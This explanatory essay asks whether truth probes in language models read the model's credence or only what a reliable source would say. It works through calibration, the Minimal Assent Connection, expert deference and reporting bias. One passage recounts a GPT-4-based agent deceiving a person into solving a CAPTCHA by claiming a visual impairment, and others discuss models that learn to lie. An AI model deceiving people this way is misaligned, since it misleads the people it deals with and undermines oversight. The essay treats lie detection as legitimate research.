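# Whether truth can be distinguished from likelihood inside a next-token predictor

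## Text likelihood, credence and truth probes

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given any stretch of text. Developers train it only to predict what people wrote, using an enormous body of writing. Yet researchers have found that true and false sentences produce systematically different patterns of activity inside these models. Machine-learning researchers and philosophers disagree about whether these patterns represent which statements are true or only what some kind of writer would be likely to say.

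### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an illustrative model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

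The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplication:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the probability that the text continues "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In practice, people add logarithms instead, because products of many small numbers are unwieldy. Since no factor exceeds 1, a sentence can never be more probable than its opening words. Two sentences with the same meaning usually get different probabilities, because the formula depends only on wording.

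The first and longest phase of training is pretraining. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, each step feeds the model the beginning of a passage, such as a Wikipedia article, and slightly adjusts its parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. This procedure reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all positions of −log P(actual next token). If the next word is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss at that position is 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If the model gave it only 0.08, the loss is 2.53.

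A model gets the lowest loss by matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that half of all documents containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and half with "Canberra", and that nothing earlier in a document helps predict which. The best prediction is then 0.5 for each, although only Canberra is the capital. Pretraining text has no "true/false" labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. Learning to distinguish true statements from false ones may still lower the loss, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a toy model in which this happens, described in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*.

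Low loss also tends to bring calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a weak form of calibration in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They take every string to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, and compare the total probability the model assigns to those strings with their share of the training distribution. If the totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those strings by a common factor would reduce the loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) concludes that any model flexible enough to make this correction should end up with only a small difference between the totals. Calibration here is measured against the training text, so a well-calibrated model can still give high probability to common mistakes.

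### What post-training changes

A base model has only been pretrained. The assistants most people use are post-trained, meaning that developers have trained them further. In instruction tuning, the model trains on commands and questions paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it produces several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes the kind of answer they rate highly more probable. Herrmann and Levinstein's summary is that the models "get better at telling users what they want to hear."

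Post-training changes what an output probability means. In a base model, it estimates how a document continues. After post-training, it also reflects which answers earned approval, and calibration can suffer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated. It contrasts base models with post-trained ones, which may drift away from calibration. That drift is not always a defect. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that has stopped inventing facts should be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it no longer reproduces the distribution of the text. The base model is still the cleaner case for studying what a model learns from prediction alone.

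### Three quantities that can come apart

Text likelihood is the probability a model gives to a string of words as text, usually computed in log form by adding the log probabilities of its tokens.

Source-conditional likelihood is the probability that a given kind of source, such as a careful reference work, would assert a claim or agree with it when asked. A language model can supply such probabilities because a prompt can set up a speaker and a question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a common version called P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. The prompt gives six examples, then presents a statement and asks whether it is correct, with A for "correct" and B for "incorrect". The score is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), so if A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the score is 0.75. It is unclear whose agreement this measures, but presumably it is that of whoever would be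 answering such a quiz, and the six examples help determine who that is.

Credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a proposition is true. A proposition is what a sentence says about the world, regardless of its wording, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" express the same proposition and should get the same credence. Credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. Text likelihoods differ with wording, and the likelihoods of a sentence and its negation don't add up to 1.

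One way economists and philosophers get people to reveal their credences is to pay them by the Brier score. Someone who announces the number x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. For a person whose real credence is p, the expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(p − x), so it is highest when they announce their real credence, x = p. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this does not work on a language model, which cannot collect the money and might not care about it, so they propose looking at its internal states instead.

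*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a statement as true for a model if its probability, given the model's internal knowledge, reaches a threshold, false if the probability of its negation reaches a threshold, and neither if both fall short. With both thresholds at 0.9, a statement with credence 0.6 would be neither.

The sentence "Humans have only five senses" is false, since balance is also a sense, but people repeat it so often that its text likelihood is high for a sentence of its length. Its source-conditional likelihood varies, because a children's book would very probably assert it and a physiology textbook would not. A reader who had absorbed both books and knew which to trust would have a low credence in it. The myth also appears in research data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found the sentence "Humans have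 five senses", followed by the usual list, in a dataset of scientific facts used in research on truth probes, and remarked that it is not unambiguously true.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives an example of a true sentence that hardly anyone writes: "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." ("Nariz" means "nose".) Its text likelihood is tiny because nobody has a reason to write it, and there is almost no chance that a Spanish dictionary would print it. But the dictionary's editor would certainly agree with it if asked, and anyone who knows Spanish has a credence near 1 in it. The definition of source-conditional likelihood has to mention both asserting and assenting because a source can assent to a sentence that it would almost never assert.

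These examples easily separate text likelihood from the other two quantities. Credence is harder to separate from source-conditional likelihood. The two differ when the source is the children's book but roughly agree when it is the physiology textbook, and one can always try a better source. The argument that credence is just likelihood given a reliable source starts from this observation.

### Activations, probes and truth directions

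The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers that repeatedly transform it. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In the models discussed here, information flows only forward through the text. When the model processes "The earth is round", the vectors at "The" contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, while those at "round" can contain information from all of it. Levinstein and Herrmann reason that if the model works out anything about whether the sentence is true, this should be found at the last token, in a layer late enough that the model has already processed the grammar. Marks and Tegmark use the activations at the full stop that ends the sentence.

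A truth probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to tell true statements from false ones. The researcher collects statements with known truth values, runs each through the language model, and records one activation vector x per statement. The probe receives only x, not the text, and training it does not change the language model. In the simplest case the probe computes σ(θ · x), where θ is a vector of adjustable weights and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ so that the outputs match the known truth values as closely as possible. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It subtracts the average activation, fits θ by logistic regression on 70% of the statements, and tests the probe on the remaining 30%.

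The vector θ picks out a truth direction, a line in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Activation space has thousands of dimensions, but it can be pictured in two, with true statements forming one cloud of points, false statements forming another, and the truth direction running from the false cloud to the true one. Marks and Tegmark's "mass-mean" probe sets θ to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. They prefer it to logistic regression, which finds the best dividing boundary, because that boundary can tilt to avoid interference from an unrelated feature, so that θ no longer points along the feature of interest. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that logistic regression and another linear method were the most accurate, ahead of a small neural network. Accuracy peaked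 in the middle layers.

The basic score for a probe is its accuracy on held-out statements, where guessing gets 50% if half the statements are true. Transfer is a harder test. The researcher trains the probe on sentences about cities, for example, and scores it on Spanish vocabulary. A probe can pass the accuracy test by finding information that the model never uses, so researchers also use a still harder test, intervention. They add θ to the activation of a false statement while the model is running and check whether the model now answers "TRUE" when asked about it. Marks and Tegmark scale the result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the altered false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

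Contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, looks for a truth probe without using labels, so the researcher does not have to know which statements are true. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose two outputs add up to about 1 without both being near 0.5. Its weakness is that many properties besides truth meet these conditions, as Levinstein and Herrmann show. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1.

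Post-training seems to change truth directions little. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and applied them to the activations of its instruction-tuned version. Across six datasets, these probes came within four percentage points of probes trained on the tuned model itself, and were sometimes better. Most of what the truth probes detect therefore seems to come from pretraining. By contrast, the direction associated with refusing requests transferred poorly. Adding the tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. However, Du and colleagues recorded the activations for the truth probes at the end of a prompt that primed the model to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". At that point the model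 is computing which answer comes next, so a direction found there could represent assent.

### What a probe might be reading

The same doubt applies to truth probes generally. A probe that separates true from false statements may be reading an estimate of how things are or an estimate of what some source would say. High accuracy does not settle which, because researchers can only use statements whose truth value they are sure of, and the true ones are mostly also found in textbooks, accepted by scientists and believed by most people. A probe for any of these properties would score about as well as a probe for truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot use their simple, uncontroversial sentences to distinguish truth from what is widely believed. The number that a probe outputs also need not be the model's credence, even if the model has one. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe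 to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster predicts the market correctly by reversing everything the uncle says, but these predictions are not what the uncle believes.

A truth probe could help catch false statements that a model has grounds to reject. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI reported in 2023, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. A probe that read the model's estimate of what is true could flag such a lie even if the model had not written down its reasoning. A probe for what textbooks assert or most people believe would be of little use here, since neither covers the agent's claim about itself. A probe for expert opinion would also repeat any errors the experts make.

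There are roughly three views of what a probe could find. The identity view holds that a predictor's credence is just a source-conditional likelihood for a reliable source. The separate-variable view holds that a predictor can have an internal estimate of how things are, which it uses to predict what each source would say. This estimate would be a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model infers because it helps predict what is observed. The no-belief view, which Levinstein and Herrmann attribute to Murray Shanahan and to Emily Bender and colleagues, holds that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs or credences.

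## The argument that credence is likelihood given a reliable source

The argument for the identity view runs from how developers train a predictor to what its credences could be:

1. Pretraining scores a model only on the probabilities it gives to text.
2. Everything the model computes therefore serves some conditional distribution over text, that is, some set of probabilities for what comes next given what came before.
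3. One of these distributions covers what an accurate and sincere source would say. It gives high probability to whatever is true by the model's lights.
4. This leaves no further job for a credence to do. The model's credence in a claim just is the probability that such a source would assert the claim or agree with it.

The argument equates credence only with the probabilities the model gives when it is predicting a good source, such as the physiology textbook rather than the children's book. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in general, a false statement can have a high text likelihood if it is a plausible continuation.

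The argument's premise about scoring is true of base models. Two models that give the same probabilities to every text get the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. Post-training can reward correct answers directly, so the argument applies less clearly to post-trained models.

Even if everything in a predictor serves prediction, the predictor could still contain a separate estimate of truth, because one computation can serve many distributions. If a model computed whether humans have only five senses, it could use the result to predict the textbook, the children's book and a character who always lies. The result would serve prediction, but it would also be the kind of estimate that the separate-variable view describes. To defend the identity view, one has to show either that predictors contain no such shared estimate or that the estimate is just one of the distributions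 it serves.

The phrase "by the model's lights" is also ambiguous. If it means "according to the model's credences", the argument uses the notion it is meant to explain. If it means "according to what the model expects a good source to say", then step 3 is true but nearly tautological, since the model expects good sources to say what it expects them to say.

The remaining argument is that credences are unnecessary if source-conditional likelihoods explain everything a model does. Philosophers have proposed reductions of human credence too. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold that credences are beliefs about evidential probabilities, which are roughly degrees to which the evidence supports a claim. The identity view is more radical because it reduces credence to probabilities of text, while their reduction still leaves a believer with beliefs about how probable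 claims about the world are.

### A model with worlds and sources

A small formal model makes the argument easier to assess. Let w stand for a possible state of the world and r for a kind of source. The probability of a text is then a sum over all combinations of the two:

P(text) = Σ_w Σ_r P(w) P(r) P(text | w, r)

Here P(w) is the probability the predictor assigns to that state of the world, P(r) is how common that kind of source is, and P(text | w, r) is how likely such a source is to write the text if the world is in that state. The formula assumes that the mix of sources does not depend on the facts.

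Suppose the predictor's credence in some claim p is 0.10, meaning that the worlds in which p is true have a total probability of 0.10. Of the sources that might answer the question whether p, 30% are reliable and answer correctly 95% of the time. The other 70% say yes 80% of the time whatever the facts. A reliable source says yes either because p is true and it answers correctly, or because p is false and it makes a mistake:

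0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

Across all sources, the probability of a yes is

0.30 × 0.14 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.602

So the predictor expects a yes more often than not, although it considers p 90% likely to be false. Looking only at reliable sources removes most of the discrepancy. The rest comes from their mistakes, and anyone who knows how often they make mistakes can correct for it. If c is the credence and e the error rate, the probability of a yes is a = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e, which rearranges to

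c = (a − e) / (1 − 2e)

With a = 0.14 and e = 0.05, this is 0.09 / 0.90, which gives back the credence of 0.10. The correction is sensitive to the error rate. Someone who thought reliable sources were wrong 10% of the time would get 0.04 / 0.80, or 0.05, half the right figure.

In this model, credence and the probability that a reliable source would assent can each be defined in terms of the other once the error rate is fixed. But this is weak support for saying that they are the same thing, because the conversion also works for unreliable sources. If the credence is 0.10, a liar who gives the wrong answer 95% of the time would say yes with probability 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, and the formula with e = 0.95 turns 0.86 back into 0.10. Nobody would conclude from this that credence is the probability that a liar would assent. The conversion fails only for the careless 70%, whose answers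 don't depend on whether p is true.

The calculation also derived 0.14 from the credence, P(w), so a defender of the separate-variable view can say that the estimate of the world comes first and the source's answer follows from it. A defender of the identity view can reply that w is a variable introduced by whoever wrote the formula, and that the predictor need not represent it. A predictor could store 0.14 for reliable sources and 0.80 for the others and give exactly the same answers, without 0.10 appearing anywhere inside it.

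That reply works for a single answer, but less well when two sources answer the same question in one document. If their errors are independent, the probability that two reliable sources both say yes is 0.10 × 0.95² + 0.90 × 0.05² = 0.0925. Once one has said yes, the probability that the other will too rises from 0.14 to 0.0925 / 0.14, or about 0.66. A predictor that had stored only the rate of 0.14 would predict the second answer less accurately and have a higher loss. It could store separate numbers for every combination of sources and answers, but it would be much more compact to keep one estimate of whether p is true, along with each source's error rate. Training on text alone can therefore favour something that works like P(w).

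Proponents of the identity view can also answer this by using a panel of reliable sources instead of one, which may be the best formal version of the view. The probability that most of a panel of three would say yes is about 0.106, and it approaches 0.10 as the panel grows. One could define credence as the probability that most of a very large panel would assent. This is purely a probability of text and needs no correction for errors, but the sources must make their mistakes independently. The definition also leaves open how the predictor arrives at the number, which is what the separate-variable view is about.

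A credence of 0.10 also presupposes limited evidence. If p is actually false, 5% of reliable sources say yes. A model that had seen thousands of reliable sources answer the question would have learned that rate and would predict 5% rather than 14%. So a model has intermediate credences only on questions that its training text doesn't settle.

The formula is easy to misread if w stands for what a speaker believes rather than for how things are. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) write the probability of a text as a similar average over world states, but w is the speaker's belief state, and p(w) is the probability that a contributor to the corpus has those beliefs. They use this to prove that text probabilities can carry information about meaning. In the simplest case, speakers pick sentences at random from those they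 believe. A speaker who has just said "John has at least two cats" is as likely to say "John has at least one cat" next as to repeat the first sentence, because everyone who believes the first also believes the second. If the second sentence were about dogs, some speakers would believe only the first, so speakers would be less likely to say the second than to repeat the first. One sentence entails another exactly when these two probabilities are equal. Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for speakers who try to be informative and brief.

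A model cannot infer how many cats John has just from which sentences follow from which. Merrill and colleagues point out that the training text can contain false statements even if every speaker is truthful, because truthful speakers only have to believe what they say. If w is a belief state, summing p(w) over the states in which the Earth is flat gives the share of contributors who believe it is flat, not a credence that it is flat. For p(w) to be a credence, w has to be the state of the one world that all the sources describe.

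### Credence as the probability of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, offer an explicit definition of credence in terms of next-token probabilities. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection. The naive version sets a model's credence in p equal to the probability it gives to "Yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?" They make two corrections. A model can agree in other words, so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and call the total as(p). The model can also avoid the question, for example by replying that as an AI it cannot address such issues. They therefore add up the ways of dissenting as ds(p), and compare assent only with dissent:

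cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40, other expressions of agreement 0.08, expressions of disagreement 0.12, and everything else 0.40. The naive credence is 0.40, the first correction raises it to 0.48, and the second raises it to 0.48 / 0.60, or 0.80. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be enough for practical purposes.

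The definition does not mention a source, which matters a good deal for a base model because the question might appear in a quiz or on a forum, and almost anyone might be answering it. In the worked example, a prompt that leaves the speaker open gives a likelihood of 0.602 (assuming every source answers yes or no), and one that sets up a reliable source gives 0.14. Neither equals the credence, which is 0.10. Hofweber and colleagues can answer this objection, since they hold that base models do not generally have beliefs, and that models trained further for truthfulness might. Such a model usually answers as a single assistant, so there is less doubt about who is speaking.

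They also limit the definition to what they call revealed belief, because it rests on the model's answers to questions. It fails for a model that has learned to lie, that is, to assert things contrary to what it believes. Explaining such lies would require a notion of belief that does not depend on the model's output, and they leave open whether one is available. The identity view has an advantage over the bare definition here, because its defenders could say that a model lies when, speaking as itself, it asserts something it would not expect a reliable source to assert.

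*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) rejects the same ratio of assent to assent plus dissent. One of its objections is that "probably" and "unlikely" express attitudes to the claim just as "yes" and "no" do, so there seems to be no good reason to leave them out, yet nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges on purpose, because a model ought to say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and one could not check whether such phrases match the credence if they helped to determine it. This is a fair reason, but the ratio can still mislead. If a model gives "probably not" a probability of 0.94, "yes" 0.05 and "no" 0.01, the ratio is 0.83, although nearly all of the probability is on an answer that leans towards no.

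The other objection is that the probabilities change with the wording of the question. A model may answer "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" differently, although they ask the same thing, so any rule that uses only one of them is arbitrary. Averaging over many wordings would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to decide which wordings to include and how to weight them.

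Output probabilities also depend on the temperature, a setting that users adjust to make them more or less extreme. If "yes" has a probability of 0.40 and "no" 0.10, the odds are 4 to 1 and the yes-or-no credence is 0.80. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, which raises the credence to 0.94. This problem seems less serious. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* suggests that the natural choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, and a defender of the identity view has good reason to agree, since pretraining shaped the probabilities at that setting.

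Even a perfectly sincere and well-informed source may answer in a way that hides its confidence. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) gives the example of predicting the toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who always says "heads" is right 60% of the time, while someone who says "heads" on a random 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A source who wants to be accurate will therefore always say "heads", and a model that predicts this source well will give "heads" a probability of 1, although the right credence is 0.6. For the probabilities of answers to match the probabilities of events, Wagner and Abend require that the source's own estimate is correct and that the source answers at random in proportion to it, which is not a sensible way to answer questions.

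The worked example avoided this problem because the reliable sources usually knew whether p was true, so the predictor's uncertainty about p became uncertainty about what they would say. When the source is as uncertain as the predictor, credences of 0.1 and 0.4 both make "no" the certain answer, and no formula can recover the credence from that answer.

Unprompted assertions are no easier to interpret. Some philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know or are certain of. In *Assertion Is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) start from recent work holding that belief requires relatively little confidence, and argue that assertion requires no more than belief does. If they are right, a sincere source might assert a claim while having only fairly modest credence in it.

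Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write out probabilities instead of taking them from its token probabilities. A source that wants to be accurate has no reason to distort the written numbers, because its own estimate is the accurate answer when it is asked for a probability. The identity view could adopt this method and define credence as the average of the numbers that a reliable source would report. This would bring the view close to how formal epistemologists describe deference to experts.

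### Deferring to an expert

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the standard account of deference to Haim Gaifman, who in 1988 called a probability assignment "expert" for someone if merely learning it would make that person adopt it. As a formula,

P(p | the expert's probability for p is x) = x

If the local weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1, someone who treats the forecaster as an expert also gives it 0.1. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle applies the same rule to a person's own future opinions, and David Lewis's Principal Principle applies it to objective chances.

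The formula also covers cases in which the expert has not yet spoken. My credence must then equal the average of the possible forecasts, each weighted by how probable I find it. Someone who thinks the forecaster is equally likely to announce 0.1 or 0.7 should have a credence of 0.4 in rain. This looks very much like the identity view, with the forecaster as the reliable source.

Deferring still seems different from having a credence, because the formula relates two sets of probabilities. The P on the left belongs to the person who defers, and it includes opinions about what the expert thinks. For people these opinions are further credences, so deference cannot be all there is to credence. A defender of the identity view can answer that a predictor is different, because its opinions about what a source will say are its text probabilities, which everyone agrees it has.

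Another difficulty is deciding which expert to trust. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that complete deference is rarely reasonable. Someone who learns that a weather forecaster is confident of snow will expect snow, but will conclude that the forecaster is crazy on learning that she is confident it will rain eggplants. People use their existing beliefs about the world to judge who is reliable.

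The same thing happens in the worked example, where a yes to p from a source of unknown quality lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.14 / 0.602, or about 0.07. If the predictor's credence in p had been 0.90 instead of 0.10, the same answer would have raised that probability slightly, to 0.32. So the credence affects which sources count as reliable. However, the calculation uses only the share of reliable sources and the rates at which sources say yes, so a defender of the identity view can describe it without mentioning the world. Elga's example shows that nobody should defer unconditionally to a particular forecaster, but it doesn't show that a predictor needs a credence beyond its expectations about forecasters.

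Elga's distinction between deferring to someone's information and deferring to their judgment causes the identity view more trouble. (Ned Hall also distinguished two kinds of expert, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004).) Suppose that a person has been secretly seeding the clouds and the forecaster doesn't know. The forecaster's 5% for rain is then too low, however good the forecaster's judgment is. Elga's advice is to adopt the probability the forecaster would have after learning about the seeding:

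P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the claim and X is the extra information. Elga calls an advisor treated in this way a guru. A language model has read far more than any one author, so there will nearly always be an X. The right source for it to consult is then one who knows everything the model has picked up and judges it well. No actual author is like that, and the opinion of such a source is hard to tell apart from what people ordinarily mean by the credence the model ought to have.

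A person can also defer to someone without sharing their probabilities. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that the most popular principles of deference become inconsistent when experts are less than certain that they deserve it. *Local Trust* describes an alternative in which trusting an expert means preferring to use the expert's probabilities for decisions. In its example, Alice is overconfident when she is 75% confident, but a person may still do better by letting her choose, whatever the payoffs. That person trusts Alice and has a credence below 0.75. A predictor in the same position would expect Alice to say 75% but expect such claims to come true less often than that. Its credence would have to be the corrected figure, and Alice does not supply the correction.

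### What "reliable" can mean

These difficulties lead to a dilemma about the word "reliable". It could mean that the source asserts p exactly when p is true. The error rate is then zero, so the probability that the source asserts p equals the probability of p, whoever is assigning the probabilities. A doctor's credence that a patient has measles equals the probability the doctor gives to an infallible oracle saying "measles", but we learn nothing from this about how doctors form opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the function that gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood as presumably "the ultimate expert", since knowing its values should override anything another expert says. Deferring to that expert amounts to trying to get things right.

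The best reply is that the claim about predictors is substantive even if the equation is trivial. The doctor can examine the patient, but a base model has learned only from text, so "what a perfect source would say" may be the only form in which it can represent truth. It might arrive at this by extrapolating from forum posts to newspapers to reference works, and then to a source better than any of them. This claim about what happens inside the network could be false. Its weak point is that no infallible author contributed to the training text, so training never scored a prediction about one. The model's prediction for such a source depends on how it generalises. It could extrapolate from what good authors tend to say, or it could use its own estimate of the facts, and only the former would support the identity view.

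Alternatively, "reliable" could refer to actual authors, such as the writers of careful reference works. This gives the view content, but the model's credences then inherit those authors' errors. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat, and argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% probability for that reason. Restricting the sources to scientists solves this case, but not mistakes that scientists share. Authors also don't write down what is obvious, which is why the definition counts assent as well as assertion. And their knowledge is limited; for example, no reference work covers whether a program someone wrote this morning has a bug.

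A defender of the identity view can respond to the problem of errors by noting that a predictor is not limited to copying one author. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay that offers "quick takes" rather than new experiments, suggests that models aggregate many human answers, weighting them by relevance and by whether the source tends to be truthful. It compares this to combining forecasts, which outperforms most individual forecasters. If three sources are each wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if every reference work copies the same mistake on 3% of questions, combining them cannot reduce the error rate below 3%. A model also trained on the original measurements might detect such a mistake, and would then expect the reference works to assert something in which it had little confidence. The defender can say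 that the right source is one who has checked the measurements, but each such change makes the source less like any actual author and more like the infallible one.

A defender of the identity view can reply that, on questions no author has answered, the reliable source would work out the answer if asked. Suppose a model has never seen any discussion of whether 2,491 is prime. A careful mathematician would say it is not, because 2,491 is 47 × 53. The model can reliably predict that answer only by doing the arithmetic or something equivalent. The defender can describe this as predicting the mathematician, but the mathematician adds only the assumption that the answer will be correct, and the model could use the same result to predict what a liar would say.

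## Why what is said and what is true differ even for an ideal predictor

The identity view counts both asserting a claim and agreeing with it, but it is much weaker if it relies on assertion, because even a sincere source that is never wrong chooses which facts to mention. A predictor that learns perfectly what such a source says learns those choices along with the facts.

### Reporting bias

Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that everyone who writes about a banana has seen it and describes it correctly. Writers mention the colour of only 2% of yellow bananas, because readers will assume that a banana is yellow, but they mention the colour of 40% of green ones. Of all the bananas in the text, a share of 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 have the label "yellow" and 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040 have the label "green". When a writer mentions a colour, the probability that it is green is

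0.040 / (0.040 + 0.018) = 0.69

A perfect predictor gives "green" a probability of 0.69 at that point, although the true share of green bananas is 0.10. Nobody has lied or made a mistake, and any other probability would raise the predictor's loss.

The figure 0.69 is not a credence that a banana is green. The writers are accurate, so any banana they call green is green. But getting credences from their assertions requires the reverse, that they call every green banana green, and here they do so only 40% of the time.

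Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this tendency to leave out the obvious. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books corpus, so the real text is even more lopsided than the example. They asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with text. In the books, writers attached a colour to objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects such as shirts and cars. For objects with one typical colour, the colour mentioned most often in the books was the crowdworkers' top choice in only 44% of cases. The language models that Paik and colleagues tested, including GPT-2, produced colours that correlated more strongly with the text than with the crowdworkers'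 judgments.

A predictor that had the mention rates could undo the bias by dividing 0.018 by 0.02 and 0.040 by 0.40, which gives the true shares of 0.90 and 0.10. But it couldn't work out those rates from the colour words alone, because the text would be the same if half of all bananas were yellow and writers mentioned the colour of 3.6% of yellow bananas and 8% of green ones. It could use other documents, such as a grocer's guide to ripening, to distinguish the two cases. If it used one estimate of the share of yellow bananas to predict both the guide and the passing mentions, it would have the kind of latent variable that the separate-variable view describes. So a model can work out the true share despite reporting bias, but the probability it gives to a volunteered description doesn't measure that share.

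### Asking directly

A defender of the identity view can reply that the view should rely on assent to questions, as the Minimal Assent Connection does, and ignore volunteered statements. If someone asks "What colour is the banana?" and the person answering has looked, the answer is "green" 10% of the time, because the question makes people state what they would otherwise have left out. This reply deals with the banana example as it stands.

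However, people also choose what to ask. Suppose that someone in the text asks about the colour of 1% of yellow bananas and 10% of green ones, because shoppers worry about unripe fruit. If 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, the yellow bananas asked about make up 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all bananas, and the green ones 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010. A perfect predictor therefore gives "green" a probability of 0.53, correctly using the question as evidence about the banana. It would give 0.10 only if the prompt made clear that nothing about this banana led to the question, for example by presenting it as one item in an inspection of a whole shipment. On the identity view, the relevant probability is therefore that a source would assent if asked for no particular reason. Most questions in the training text were asked for a reason, so the model has to extrapolate to estimate this probability.

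An ideal predictor would distinguish a passing mention from an answer about what is typical, and there is some evidence that better models do this well. Paik and colleagues used prompts such as "Most bananas are", which already call for a general claim, and their small models still followed the biased text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models trained only on language can overcome the kind of reporting bias that comes from which words occur near each other. The small models' failures were thus at least partly failures to predict well.

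The result is less encouraging for models trained on images and their captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) identifies reporting bias in captions as a key reason these models struggle with basic reasoning. Its scaling trends suggest that more data and larger models alone do not help, though it cautions that these trends may not hold at much larger scales. It proposes giving caption writers instructions that elicit the missing information. One possible reason for the difference is that captions are almost all volunteered statements, while ordinary text also contains explanations and answers to questions.

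### One coin and three correct outputs

Asking directly works for the banana because the person answering has looked at it. When nobody has looked, Wagner and Abend distinguish three things that a model's output probabilities might be meant to match. Their biased coin, with a 60% chance of heads, is again a useful example.

Suppose a coin has a 0.60 probability of landing heads, but writers, out of habit, write "heads" 75% of the time. The correct output for "heads" depends on the predictor's aim. If the aim is to estimate the distribution of text, the output should be 0.75. If the aim is to estimate the probability of the event, it should be 0.60. If the aim is to predict the best response, it should be 1. (Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models generally favour heads even when the prompt says that the coin is fair.)

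The text and the event get the same probability when the writer saw the toss and always reports it faithfully. Wagner and Abend's analysis therefore supports the direct-question reply for such writers, but undermines it for writers who are guessing and always say "heads".

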